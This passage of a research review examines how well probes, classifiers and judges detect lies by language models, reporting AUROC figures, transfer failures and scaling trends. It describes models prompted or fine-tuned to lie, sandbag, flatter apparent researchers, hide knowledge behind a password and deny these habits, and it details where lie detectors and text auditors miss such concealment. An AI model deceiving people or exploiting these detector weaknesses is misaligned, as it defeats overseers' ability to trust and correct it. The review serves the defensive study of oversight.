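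Al Zami and colleagues tested other directions on 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." In Llama, directions computed from honest and deceptive roleplay separated the two groups no better than random directions did. A direction based on knowledge did better, separating lies from honest replies in two of the four models and narrowly in a third. To compute it, they gave the model questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer, followed each with the same denial, and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets of questions. For this kind of lie, detecting that the model knows the answer seems easier than detecting that it is being deceptive.

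Probes trained on actual lies also transferred poorly. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on a single dataset had an average AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on others. Al Zami and colleagues also tested six detectors at stricter thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's own honest answers, which avoids comparing lies with unrelated chat. No detector caught more than 47% of lies on any of the four models.

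Errors in the labels may account for some of the poor results. Another Liars' Bench dataset also uses hazardous questions, but the model lies by choosing a wrong answer. Cooney and colleagues had a language model without safety restrictions check the answers marked as correct for Llama 3.3 70B's responses. It disagreed in 34% of the cases with the label "lie" and 13% of those with the label "honest". If all these cases had the wrong label, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only

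$$0.5 + \frac{1 - 0.34 - 0.13}{2} \approx 0.77$$

Some of the disputed labels may be correct, since a model that believes a wrong answer can still lie about it. Label errors on this scale would pull a good detector's AUROC towards 0.5 but not far below it, so they would not explain a score of 0.12.

Results varied as much when Natarajan and colleagues tested the instruction recipe on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B. The AUROC averaged 0.689, but was 0.984 on a game in which the model is explicitly prompted to lie and 0.374 on a dataset where it is pressured to contradict facts it has learned. Probes trained directly on each dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained information that separates the classes.

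They then trained 2,000 probes to see which choices mattered and repeated this analysis on Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how much of the variation in the probes' AUROC each choice explained.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the two instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, and that different kinds of deception need different probes. But the results would be similar if each probe had learned some other effect of its instructions. In Gemma, choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but required labelled examples from each one. A single pair of instructions, chosen using examples from three of the datasets, reached only 0.721.

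Fine-tuned lie detectors, like linear probes, transfer poorly to new types of lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to classify whether a response was a lie (*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, 2026). AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other types. Transfer worked best between similar settings. For instance, a detector trained on false claims of being unable to produce text art also worked when a model deliberately played chess badly.

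Transfer can look perfect if the training and test data share a format. In *Rift* (2026), a probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on lies about geography separated lies from honest answers about science and history without error. All three topics used the same template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template. More encouragingly, Casademunt and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on unrelated data helped detect false statements by Qwen3 models about politically sensitive subjects in China, such as the Tiananmen protests. The models often make such statements but sometimes answer correctly, and the falsehoods come from the developer's training rather than a researcher's instructions.

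### Scores well below 0.5

In 2026, an independent researcher tested whether deception probes transfer between Apollo Research's three datasets in five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, the researcher trained one probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two, using the same relative depth as the original study. On new examples from the training dataset, the average AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.91 across models. Across the 30 tests on a different dataset, the average was 0.468.

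Probes trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging did worst:

| Model | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.221 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.186 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.273 |

An AUROC of 0.157 is well below the 0.5 expected from chance, so the probe's ranking is informative but reversed. Multiplying every score by −1 would give an AUROC of 1 − 0.157 = 0.843, which is quite good, but a developer would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know that the sign was wrong. Without them, the developer would look for deception among the high-scoring responses, where it is rarer than in a random sample.

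A probe that has learned something real about deception can still rank responses backwards, much as truth probes can on negated statements. For example, if deceptive responses are longer than honest ones in the training data but shorter in the new dataset, the change in length can outweigh the signal from deception. Differences in format could have had this effect here, because the roleplaying responses are free-form conversations and the sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers. Even in the 1-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on sandbagging was almost perfect on new sandbagging examples, which suggests that some simple feature of the text distinguishes the deceptive answers from the honest ones.

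An average AUROC can hide datasets on which the probe's ranking is reversed. AUROCs of 0.9 and 0.1 on two datasets average 0.5, though the probe's scores contain information about both. In the small-model test, the five roleplaying-to-sandbagging results don't fully explain the low average, because the other 25 results average only 0.52.

Larger models have the same problem. In July 2026, teams competed to detect lies by models from three families, with 27 to 120 billion parameters. EleutherAI, an AI research group that took part, reported in August that each of the five linear probes it tested tended to rank lies as more honest than truthful answers on at least one unfamiliar dataset, by more than chance would explain.

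### Why these results do not isolate size

Probes trained with the instruction recipe had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on sandbagging in Llama 3.3 70B, but only 0.518 in Gemma 2 9B. Model size may not explain this gap, because the two models also come from different developers, each wrote its own test responses, and the probes came from different relative depths. Within Llama 3.3 70B alone, probes trained on instruction pairs have had AUROCs from 0.12 to 0.999 on different datasets, so changing the dataset can affect AUROC as much as any difference between these models.

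The test on five small models is even harder to compare with the original. Its probes were trained on examples of deception instead of instruction pairs. It also used responses written by Llama 3.3 70B, so the small models were processing another model's deceptive responses, and their activations may not resemble those of a model that is itself being deceptive. The average of 0.732 for single-dataset probes in Llama 3.3 70B is much higher than 0.468, but it comes from a different collection of datasets. Running the small-model test on Llama 3.3 70B would allow a fairer comparison.

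*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, by Wang and colleagues (Anthropic, November 2025), found that probes in the style of Apollo Research's performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Cooney and colleagues cite this as limited evidence that detection may get harder in more capable models. But Anthropic has not disclosed Claude 3.5 Haiku's parameter count, and with only one model, we can't tell whether its capability or something else about it made the probes perform poorly.

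## Deception probes in model series from 0.5 to 176 billion parameters

Three studies from 2026 compared models of different sizes to find out whether deception gets harder to detect as models grow. Their main results seem to conflict, but the studies differ in what they count as deception, and one did not use activations. *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* (Nordby, Pais and Parrack, 2026) found that probes work better on larger models. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that a change of writing style hurt a probe on a large model more than one on a small model. *Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, 2026), the study that did not use activations, found that larger models leave fewer traces when they hide what they know.

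### A gain of about 5% per tenfold increase

Nordby and colleagues trained linear probes on 12 models to detect outputs that the model "knows" are wrong. AUROC rose by about 5% for each tenfold increase in parameters, with a correlation of 0.81. The squared correlation is 0.66, so size accounts for about two thirds of the variation in AUROC between the models.

The trend across the twelve models is unlikely to be pure chance, but twelve are too few to estimate its slope precisely. If the models are treated as independent observations, the 95% interval for the slope is about 2.5% to 7.5% per tenfold increase in parameters. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because models from the same family share a design and much of their training data.

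They also found that single-layer probes are fragile. The best layer differs between models and kinds of lie, and on some kinds a single-layer probe fails completely. Combining probes from several layers raised AUROC by 29% on a test about insider trading, to 0.953, which implies a single-layer score of about 0.74. On Harm-Pressure Knowledge, the Liars' Bench dataset in which a model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, the relative gain was 78%. Wizwand's *Deception Detection on Liars' Bench Harm-Pressure Knowledge (test)*, an online table of benchmark results, lists an AUROC of 0.51 for layer 28 alone, 0.87 for three layers and 0.91 for five.

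### Why the best layer moves

Nordby and colleagues report that the direction for deception rotates gradually from one layer to the next. This explains why a probe trained on one layer doesn't work on another, but rotation alone doesn't explain why a probe fails on the layer it was trained on, since training finds the direction for that layer.

The failure makes more sense if the directions for different kinds of lie rotate differently across layers. A probe trained on one kind picks up the signal from another in proportion to the cosine of the angle between their directions. If that angle is 30 degrees in one layer, the probe picks up 87% of the second signal. At 90 degrees it picks up nothing, and at 120 degrees it rates the second kind of lie as less deceptive than honest statements.

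In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) saw such changes in Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. They trained a logistic regression probe at two depths and tested it on four Liars' Bench datasets. For comparison, they trained another probe on half of each test dataset and scored it on the other half. This second probe used activations after the same follow-up question that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used.

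| Dataset | The lie | Transferred probe, 20% depth | Transferred probe, 66% depth | Probe trained on the dataset, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | The model claims a false identity, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | The model denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | The model picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
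| Harm-Pressure Knowledge | The model denies knowing a hazardous answer | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The deeper layer is better for the first two datasets but much worse for Harm-Pressure Choice, where the ranking goes from weakly correct to clearly reversed. Neither layer suits all four datasets. Both fail on Harm-Pressure Knowledge, although the last column shows that the activations contain nearly all the information a linear probe needs.

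The best layer to probe may also depend on model size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* reports that a model's internal distinction between tests and real use is easiest to read in late layers of small Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models and in early layers of large ones. If deception behaves the same way, there is reason to distrust any size trend measured at one fixed relative depth, since that depth will suit some sizes better than others.

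### How combining layers can help

Nordby and colleagues' ensemble gives each chosen layer its own probe, and a second logistic regression learns how to weight the scores:

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{l} a_l\, s_l\Big), \qquad s_l = w_l \cdot x^{(l)} + b_l$$

Here $s_l$ is the score from layer $l$ and $a_l$ is its weight. The total is still a weighted sum of activations, so the ensemble is a linear probe on several layers at once.

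Averaging out noise cannot explain the jump in AUROC from 0.51 to 0.91. If five layers each had an AUROC of 0.51 and made independent errors, averaging their scores would raise it to only 0.52. If layer 28 contributes nothing, the other four layers would each need an AUROC of about 0.75, again with independent errors, to reach 0.91.

An ensemble can do better than that when its layers share an error. Suppose the score at an early layer measures only how hazardous the topic is, with a standard deviation of 10, and the score at a later layer is the same number, with 2 added if the answer is a lie. The early layer alone is at chance and the later one has an AUROC of 0.56, but subtracting the first score from the second separates lies from honest answers perfectly. A layer at chance can therefore improve the ensemble if the second regression gives it a negative weight.

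If the second regression's training examples include lies from the test dataset, an AUROC of 0.91 shows that several layers together contain the information, as does Moustafa and colleagues' last column. It would not show that a probe has transferred to an unfamiliar kind of lie. The ensemble could also be responding to wording, since Al Zami and colleagues' rule of flagging every denial did about as well on Llama 3.3 70B's lies in this dataset.

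Adding layers does not always improve detection. On the multiple-choice version of the same hazardous questions, Wizwand's *Deception Detection on Liars' Bench Harm-Pressure Choice (test)* lists 0.949 for layer 28 alone, 0.899 for three layers and 0.909 for five. Layer 28 is therefore the best option for detecting wrong answers, even though it fails on denials. A developer who doesn't know which kind of lie to expect might still prefer the five-layer ensemble, which scores 0.04 lower than layer 28 on the multiple-choice dataset but 0.40 higher on the denials.

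### Gemma 3 and a change of style

Kumar used four chat models from Google's Gemma 3 family. The main dataset pairs factual questions with a system prompt that tells the model either to answer honestly or to give false answers. Kumar trained a logistic regression probe on the last token of the reply at every layer and kept the best layer for each model.

| Model | AUROC of best layer | Best layer | Relative depth |
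|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.999 | 8 of 26 | 31% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 33 of 34 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.999 | 23 of 48 | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 27 of 62 | 44% |

Scores are so high at every model size that the table can't show any benefit from larger models. The best layers also follow no pattern, and when several layers are nearly perfect, a few examples can determine which one scores highest.

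Kumar then had the models reply in eight styles, among them pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang and sarcasm. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 in the 4B model and 0.485 in the 27B model, about the same as guessing. On these figures alone, probes seem to become more fragile as models grow. One possible reason is that a wider residual stream contains more directions that separate the training examples perfectly, and training on a single style does not favor the directions that still work in other styles.

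Adding four of the eight styles to the training data largely removed the problem. On the four styles left out of training, the new probe's AUROC averaged 0.979 in the 4B model and 0.983 in the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the apparent effect of size came from the narrow training data.

The reported gains, 0.220 and 0.498, compare the new probe's average on four unseen styles with the old probe's average on all eight, and the unseen styles may have been easier than the rest. The improvement in the 27B model must still be real, because the old probe averaged 0.485 overall. Even with an AUROC of 0 on the other four styles, it could have averaged at most 0.97 on the unseen ones, which is below the new probe's average. In the 4B model, the old probe could have matched the new one on the unseen styles if it had averaged 0.54 on the others. The evidence that varied training data removes a size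 effect therefore comes mainly from one model, and Kumar did not repeat the training with varied styles on the 1B or 12B model.

It is less clear that these probes detect lying. In 29 to 41% of the examples with the label "deceptive", the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. A probe that responded only to actual falsehoods could not tell those answers from honest ones, so its AUROC could be at most

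$$(1 - 0.29) + \frac{0.29}{2} \approx 0.86$$

With 41% correct answers, the limit would be about 0.80. The probes scored at least 0.998, so they must have responded to the instruction to deceive or to some other effect of it.

### Four hypotheses about geometry

Before running the experiments, Kumar wrote down four explanations of what a deception probe reads, with a test for each.

| Hypothesis | What it predicts | Result |
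|---|---|---|
| One direction | A probe trained on one kind of deception has an AUROC of at least 0.90 on the others | Rejected |
| A subspace of several dimensions | Several components work much better than one, and more components carry the signal than shuffled labels would produce | Several components work better, but none passes the shuffling test |
| A cone | Directions are asymmetric, and non-negative mixtures reconstruct the activations well | The abstract gives no verdict |
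| Entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token | Probe scores follow entropy, and removing its influence ruins the probe | Rejected |

The strongest correlation between probe scores and entropy was 0.454, and removing what entropy could predict lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

To test for several dimensions, Kumar used principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. A classifier using only the first component had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.80, depending on the model, while one using five components reached at least 0.90 in all four models. The direction of greatest variation is therefore not the one that best separates deceptive replies. These results don't establish that separating them takes more than one direction, because a linear classifier combines the five components into a single weighted sum, and the original probes were nearly perfect with one weight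 vector each.

Poor transfer between datasets is better evidence against a single universal direction. Kumar tested probes on role-playing scenarios and on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. AUROC was as low as 0.147 on a dataset the probe had not been trained on. Retraining the probe on the old data at the best layer for the new dataset lowered AUROC slightly in both models tested, by 0.048 in the 12B model and 0.028 in the 27B model.

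This result limits the scope of Nordby and colleagues' explanation. Switching to a better layer was not enough for Kumar's datasets, because the different kinds of deception did not align even there. An ensemble might still have helped by using the differences between layers, but Kumar did not test this.

### Concealment that leaves no trace in a story

Ashok and colleagues tested whether an auditor who doesn't know the topic could tell that a model is hiding knowledge. They made models conceal what they knew about athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy unless the user gave a password. The models were either instructed in the prompt to refuse or change the subject (prompted concealment) or fine-tuned to do so (trained concealment). They then had the concealing and original models write short stories on unrelated themes, and trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as a classifier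 to tell the two sets of stories apart.

Ashok and colleagues' classifier reached 98% accuracy on trained concealment and 63% on prompted concealment with Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Guessing would give 50%. For prompted concealment, its accuracy never exceeded 73%, and it usually failed when both the model and the hidden topic were new to it. Ten computer science graduate students identified 70% of the stories correctly for trained concealment and 64% for prompted concealment, though they often disagreed about individual stories.

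Trained concealment was easy to spot partly because the fine-tuning had damaged the models. Their stories were less fluent and more repetitive, averaging 228 distinct three-word sequences compared with 314 under prompted concealment.

Ashok and colleagues then repeated the test on six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Trained concealment remained easy to detect at every size, but prompted concealment became harder to detect in the larger models. For Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, they gave the classifier stories from the model under test, and it still assigned the same label to every story. Increasing the classifier to 8 or 70 billion parameters made no difference. The paper describes this as failure above 70 billion parameters, but the only known size in this group is Llama's 70 billion, because OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of its three models.

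As the researchers acknowledge, a story about a dragon contains no lie about athletes. A small model may let an irrelevant instruction affect its writing, perhaps by becoming more guarded, while a larger one follows the instruction only when it applies. The classifier would then fail because the larger model is better at ignoring irrelevant instructions, which takes no special skill at concealment. The result is still a problem for auditors who can see only text, because a model that behaves normally on every other topic shows no sign of deception there.

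Text classifiers can also fail by learning to recognise which model wrote a text rather than whether the text is deceptive. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, found that text-based detectors of sandbagging caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from different models, but 2% when both came from the same model. Ashok and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing each concealing model with its own original version.

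### Where the three results fit together

| Study | What the detector reads | What counts as deception | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordby and colleagues | Activations | Outputs the model "knows" are wrong | AUROC rises about 5% per tenfold increase |
| Kumar | Activations | Replies after an instruction to deceive | None in the original style, worse in new styles, none after varied training |
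| Ashok and colleagues | Text | Unrelated stories by a model told to hide a topic | Prompted concealment becomes undetectable |

The findings of Nordby and colleagues are compatible with those of Ashok and colleagues, because a larger model may represent a falsehood more clearly while showing fewer signs of it in its writing. Ashok and colleagues trained no activation probe, so they could not have seen such a difference. A probe on their models would probably detect the concealment instruction easily, since the instruction is in the context, but that would show only that the probe can detect a prompt.

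Training data explains most of the disagreement between Kumar and Nordby and colleagues. Probes in Gemma 3 had no room to improve in the original style, and their failures in new styles reflect the training examples more than the models. In support of this reading, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a probe based on the method of Zou and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.982 on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model's own replies but 0.201 on prewritten replies that shared a persona. The researchers' own probe, trained differently, scored 0.900 on the same prewritten replies. Both probes were tested on the same model, so model size does not explain the gap. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* attributes such failures to the components that a probe weights most heavily, which tend to encode surface features of its training data, while the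 components that transfer are more abstract.

Larger model size may improve detection on familiar data without improving transfer to other kinds of deception. In the earlier test of small Llama models on Apollo Research's datasets, AUROC on new examples of roleplaying rose from 0.863 at 1 billion parameters to 0.908 at 3 billion and 0.936 at 8 billion. But all three probes tended to score sandbagging responses as less deceptive than honest ones, and the largest model's probe did so most consistently. More varied training data may change this, since *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports better detection in larger models with bigger probes and a much larger training set.

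Even within one model family, detection does not always improve with size. In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover used a difference-in-means direction to detect deception that models had chosen themselves. The AUROC was 0.84, 0.97 and 0.92 in the 4B, 12B and 27B Gemma 3 models, and 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B. Testing only two of the Gemma sizes could therefore give a misleading trend.

### From 7 to 700 billion parameters

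Taken literally, Nordby and colleagues' trend predicts

$$\Delta \text{AUROC} \approx 0.05 \times \log_{10}\frac{700}{7} = 0.10$$

A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 on a 7-billion-parameter model would reach 0.90 at 700 billion, or 0.88 if the 5% is a relative gain, like the 78% for the ensemble. If the scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, going from 0.80 to 0.90 would raise the share of lies caught at a 1% false positive rate from 13% to 30%.

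The trend must flatten as it nears the maximum of 1, because a straight line extended from 0.95 would reach 1.05. An average over datasets may flatten earlier if some of them contain wrong labels.

Seven of the predicted 10 points come from the range that Nordby and colleagues tested, up to 176 billion parameters, and the other 3 come from beyond it. Those 3 points are no larger than the differences between individual models, since a correlation of 0.81 implies that a typical model lies about 3 points above or below the line if the 12 sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. With the uncertainty in the slope alone, the predicted total could be anywhere from 5 to 15 points.

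It is also unclear whether to count total or active parameters. Suppose the 700-billion-parameter model is a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion active parameters. The trend then predicts a gain of 10 points over a dense 7-billion-parameter model if we count total parameters, but only 3.5 if we count active ones.

All of these uncertainties are much smaller than the effect of unfamiliar data. In Gemma 3 27B, changing the style of the replies lowered the original probe's AUROC by 51 points, about ten times the trend's gain per tenfold increase in model size.

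## Lie detectors on 31 open models and on models trained to lie

Most of the deceptive answers in these model series came from prompts that asked for or encouraged them. Developers have more reason to worry about a model trained to lie, because its prompt contains no instruction to lie that a probe could detect. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested four lie detectors on both kinds of lie. The detectors tended to work better on prompted lies in more capable models, but every detector except one that reads the model's reasoning lost at least half of its margin over chance on lies instilled by fine-tuning.

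### When a false statement is a lie

Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. This is broader than everyday usage because it doesn't require an intention to deceive. Liars' Bench uses a similar definition but accepts evidence of that belief from any context, while Cooney and colleagues require the model to hold it in the conversation where it makes the statement.

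Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to say that the sky is green. Three different states could produce that same output. The model may still believe that the sky is blue and be lying, it may have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex, without representing it as false.

Smith and colleagues discuss a model that gives wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. They think this is probably a conditioned response, like an opossum playing dead, and not an attempt to make Alice believe anything. Training might also have changed which answer the model treats as right when Alice asks. A lie detector that doesn't flag such a model may be working correctly, so a low score is hard to interpret without evidence of what the model believes.

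Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a problem behaviour. For most families, they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to contradict. The creators of three families had checked only that the models showed the behaviour.

Many of these organisms were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers about its own behavior are unreliable. The team asked the ordinary chat version 40 questions about each of four hidden habits that nobody had trained into it. For each habit, it falsely admitted to having it on 7 or 8 of the 40 questions, while two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models did so on at most one.

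Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is a form of lie detection. Experimenters can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can already identify, and these may be easier to detect than other lies.

### Four detectors

| Detector | What it reads | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | The conversation, including the model's reasoning but not the system prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro grades its confidence in a lie from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a lie |
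| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | A classifier trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive |
| Did-You-Lie (DYL) probe | Activations as the model answers a follow-up question | A classifier trained on honest answers and lies, each with the same follow-up |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | Logistic regression on the 50 differences in log-probability |

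The Apollo probe follows the recipe whose published detection rate fell from 96% to 73.2% after the threshold correction. The DYL probe is new. To train it, Cooney and colleagues ask a model which country a famous city is in, under system prompts that tell it to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then double down. They keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. They then ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and train a classifier on one layer's activations at the token where it answers "yes" or "no".

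The lies that the model doubles down on matter because, if every lie ended in a confession, the probe could succeed just by recognising the word "yes". When the model doubles down on some lies, "no" follows both those lies and honest answers, so the probe has to rely on another difference between them. Earlier researchers had also added a follow-up question to the conversation, but applied a probe trained without one.

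The wording of the question matters more for some models than for others. Asking instead whether the answer had been honest or truthful lowered the median balanced accuracy across models only from 0.82 to 0.79. In DeepSeek-V3.2, it fell from 0.87 to 0.73 with "honest" and 0.78 with "truthful".

The team trained both probes and the unrelated-questions classifier separately for each model. They used about 3,000 separate examples of prompted lying to choose settings such as the layer, and set each threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

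### Prompted lies about trivia

The test of prompted lying, called Varied Deception, uses TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions and answers. Cooney and colleagues had a Claude model remove questions with wrong or ambiguous answers. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt, since a correct answer is evidence that the model knows it.

Each question then appears twice, once with one of 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and once with one of 64 that induce lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. Half of the lie-inducing prompts also tell the model to stick to its lie if challenged, which makes follow-up questions less revealing. The full set has about 5,000 examples.

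Some role-play prompts may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, then found it very hard to make the model drop the claim. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed the model's belief about its identity. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use Varied Deception mainly to compare detectors.

As in many earlier tests, a probe could also score well by detecting the system prompt's encouragement to lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* removed this clue in a test of the DYL probe on Llama 3.3 70B. The probe's AUROC was 0.901 when false answers came from personas such as a flat-earther and true ones from the default assistant, but it fell to 0.328 when both came under the same persona prompt.

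A model playing a flat-earther might believe the false answer in that context, so by Cooney and colleagues' definition the drop is only partly a failure. A simpler test avoids this problem. In one example, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the reply is either the right answer in round brackets or a wrong one in square brackets. On examples like this, the DYL probe's AUROC was 0.141, so it usually rated the correct answer as more likely to be a lie than the wrong one. The probe seems to respond partly to whether the model has followed instructions. In both tests, though, the researchers inserted some or all of the answers, whereas in Varied Deception the model writes its own.

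### Capability and size across 31 models

The 31 models range from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Cooney and colleagues compared lie detection with capability rather than size, measuring capability by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which some small models outscore much larger ones.

Balanced accuracy rose with the capability score for all four detectors, with Spearman correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. A Spearman correlation is 1 if ranking the models by capability and by balanced accuracy gives the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. With about 30 models, the 95% interval would run from just above 0 to about 0.7 for the weakest correlation and from about 0.5 to 0.85 for the strongest. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models are closely related.

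The table shows balanced accuracy for nine of the models. GLM comes from Z.ai and Kimi from Moonshot, both Chinese companies. Gemma 4 E2B has 2 billion parameters, not counting its embeddings, the lookup tables that turn tokens into numbers.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Capability score | Apollo | DYL | Unrelated questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | about 5 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
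| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 | 16 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 | 42 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| GLM-5.1 | about 750 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 1,000 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

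The two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models differ by 25 points on the Apollo probe and 14 on DYL. The newer one also beats Kimi K2.6 on both probes, with a small fraction of its parameters. Within the Qwen3 series, the Apollo probe scored 0.64, 0.74, 0.87 and 0.74 at 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, while the capability score stayed between 13 and 16. Size may matter in that series, but the probe's score fell at the largest model.

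The rise with capability also seems to stop before the top of the range. The DYL probe averaged 0.75 on the nine models with capability scores of 16 or less, 0.91 on the four that scored 42, and 0.83 on the five that scored 47 or more. The Apollo probe averaged 0.78, 0.90 and 0.88 on the same groups. The groups are too small to establish a decline, but these results give no reason to expect lies to be easiest to detect in the most capable models.

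The judge's trend is explained by which models write a chain of thought. The judge scored between 0.53 and 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma 3 models, which don't write one and are all near the bottom of the capability ranking. Without reasoning to read, the judge can't easily distinguish a lie from a mistake.

### Thirteen models trained to lie

To test lie detectors on lies that come from training, Cooney and colleagues made their own model organisms with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. One invents citations when it answers questions about AI safety, another promotes itself over rival models, and a third steers users away from anything that might harm animals. A fourth gives only praise to users who appear to be researchers at Anthropic. One silently assumes that the user is a woman and another that the user is a man, and both tailor their advice accordingly. The last gives wrong answers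 to mathematics questions in English but not in other languages. All of them deny the behaviour when a user asks about it.

The team described each behaviour in a system prompt and had a Claude model write about 2,000 questions that would bring it out or test its boundaries. The base model answered the questions with the system prompt in place, and GPT-5.5 lightly edited the responses. The team then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the base model on the questions and edited responses, including the reasoning. They did this with Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and kept 13 of the 14 resulting organisms because one did not lie consistently enough to use.

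For the lie-detection test, the team asked each organism about its hidden behaviour and about similar things it had no reason to hide. For example, the organism that assumes the user is a woman lies when it denies knowing the user's gender but is honest when it denies knowing their age. The team kept a lie only if the chain of thought clearly showed that the organism believed otherwise.

That check alone is not enough, because fine-tuning had also taught the organisms what to write in their reasoning. The team therefore also tested for the belief on tasks unlike the training data. For example, an organism that believes the user is a woman should choose the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. On tasks like this, the Qwen 3.5 gender organisms acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases and the Qwen 3.6 gender organisms in 78%. The mathematics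 organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including one disguised as a hedge fund interview puzzle.

A model that acts on a belief in one task may not hold it in another. Hollinsworth and colleagues later found signs that the mathematics organism may not hold its belief when a user simply asks about it. Their detectors did much better when the conversation already contained an example of the organism underperforming.

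### How far detection falls

The table gives the median scores that Cooney and colleagues report for the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| DYL probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

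A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that the detector flags lies only 4 percentage points more often than honest answers. For the DYL probe, the difference is 30 points. Yet the two probes rank the answers equally well, with an AUROC of 0.75 each, so part of the gap in balanced accuracy must come from their thresholds.

We can estimate how large that part is. If the scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold gives a balanced accuracy of

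$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.75 gives 0.68. The DYL probe is already close to that limit, so a better threshold would hardly help it. For the Apollo probe, about half of the fall from 0.85 to 0.52 comes from worse ranking, and the other half from a threshold that suits ordinary chat but not these denials. Finding a better threshold would require labelled lies from the organism, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't have. The unrelated-questions classifier would reach only about 0.59 even with the best threshold.

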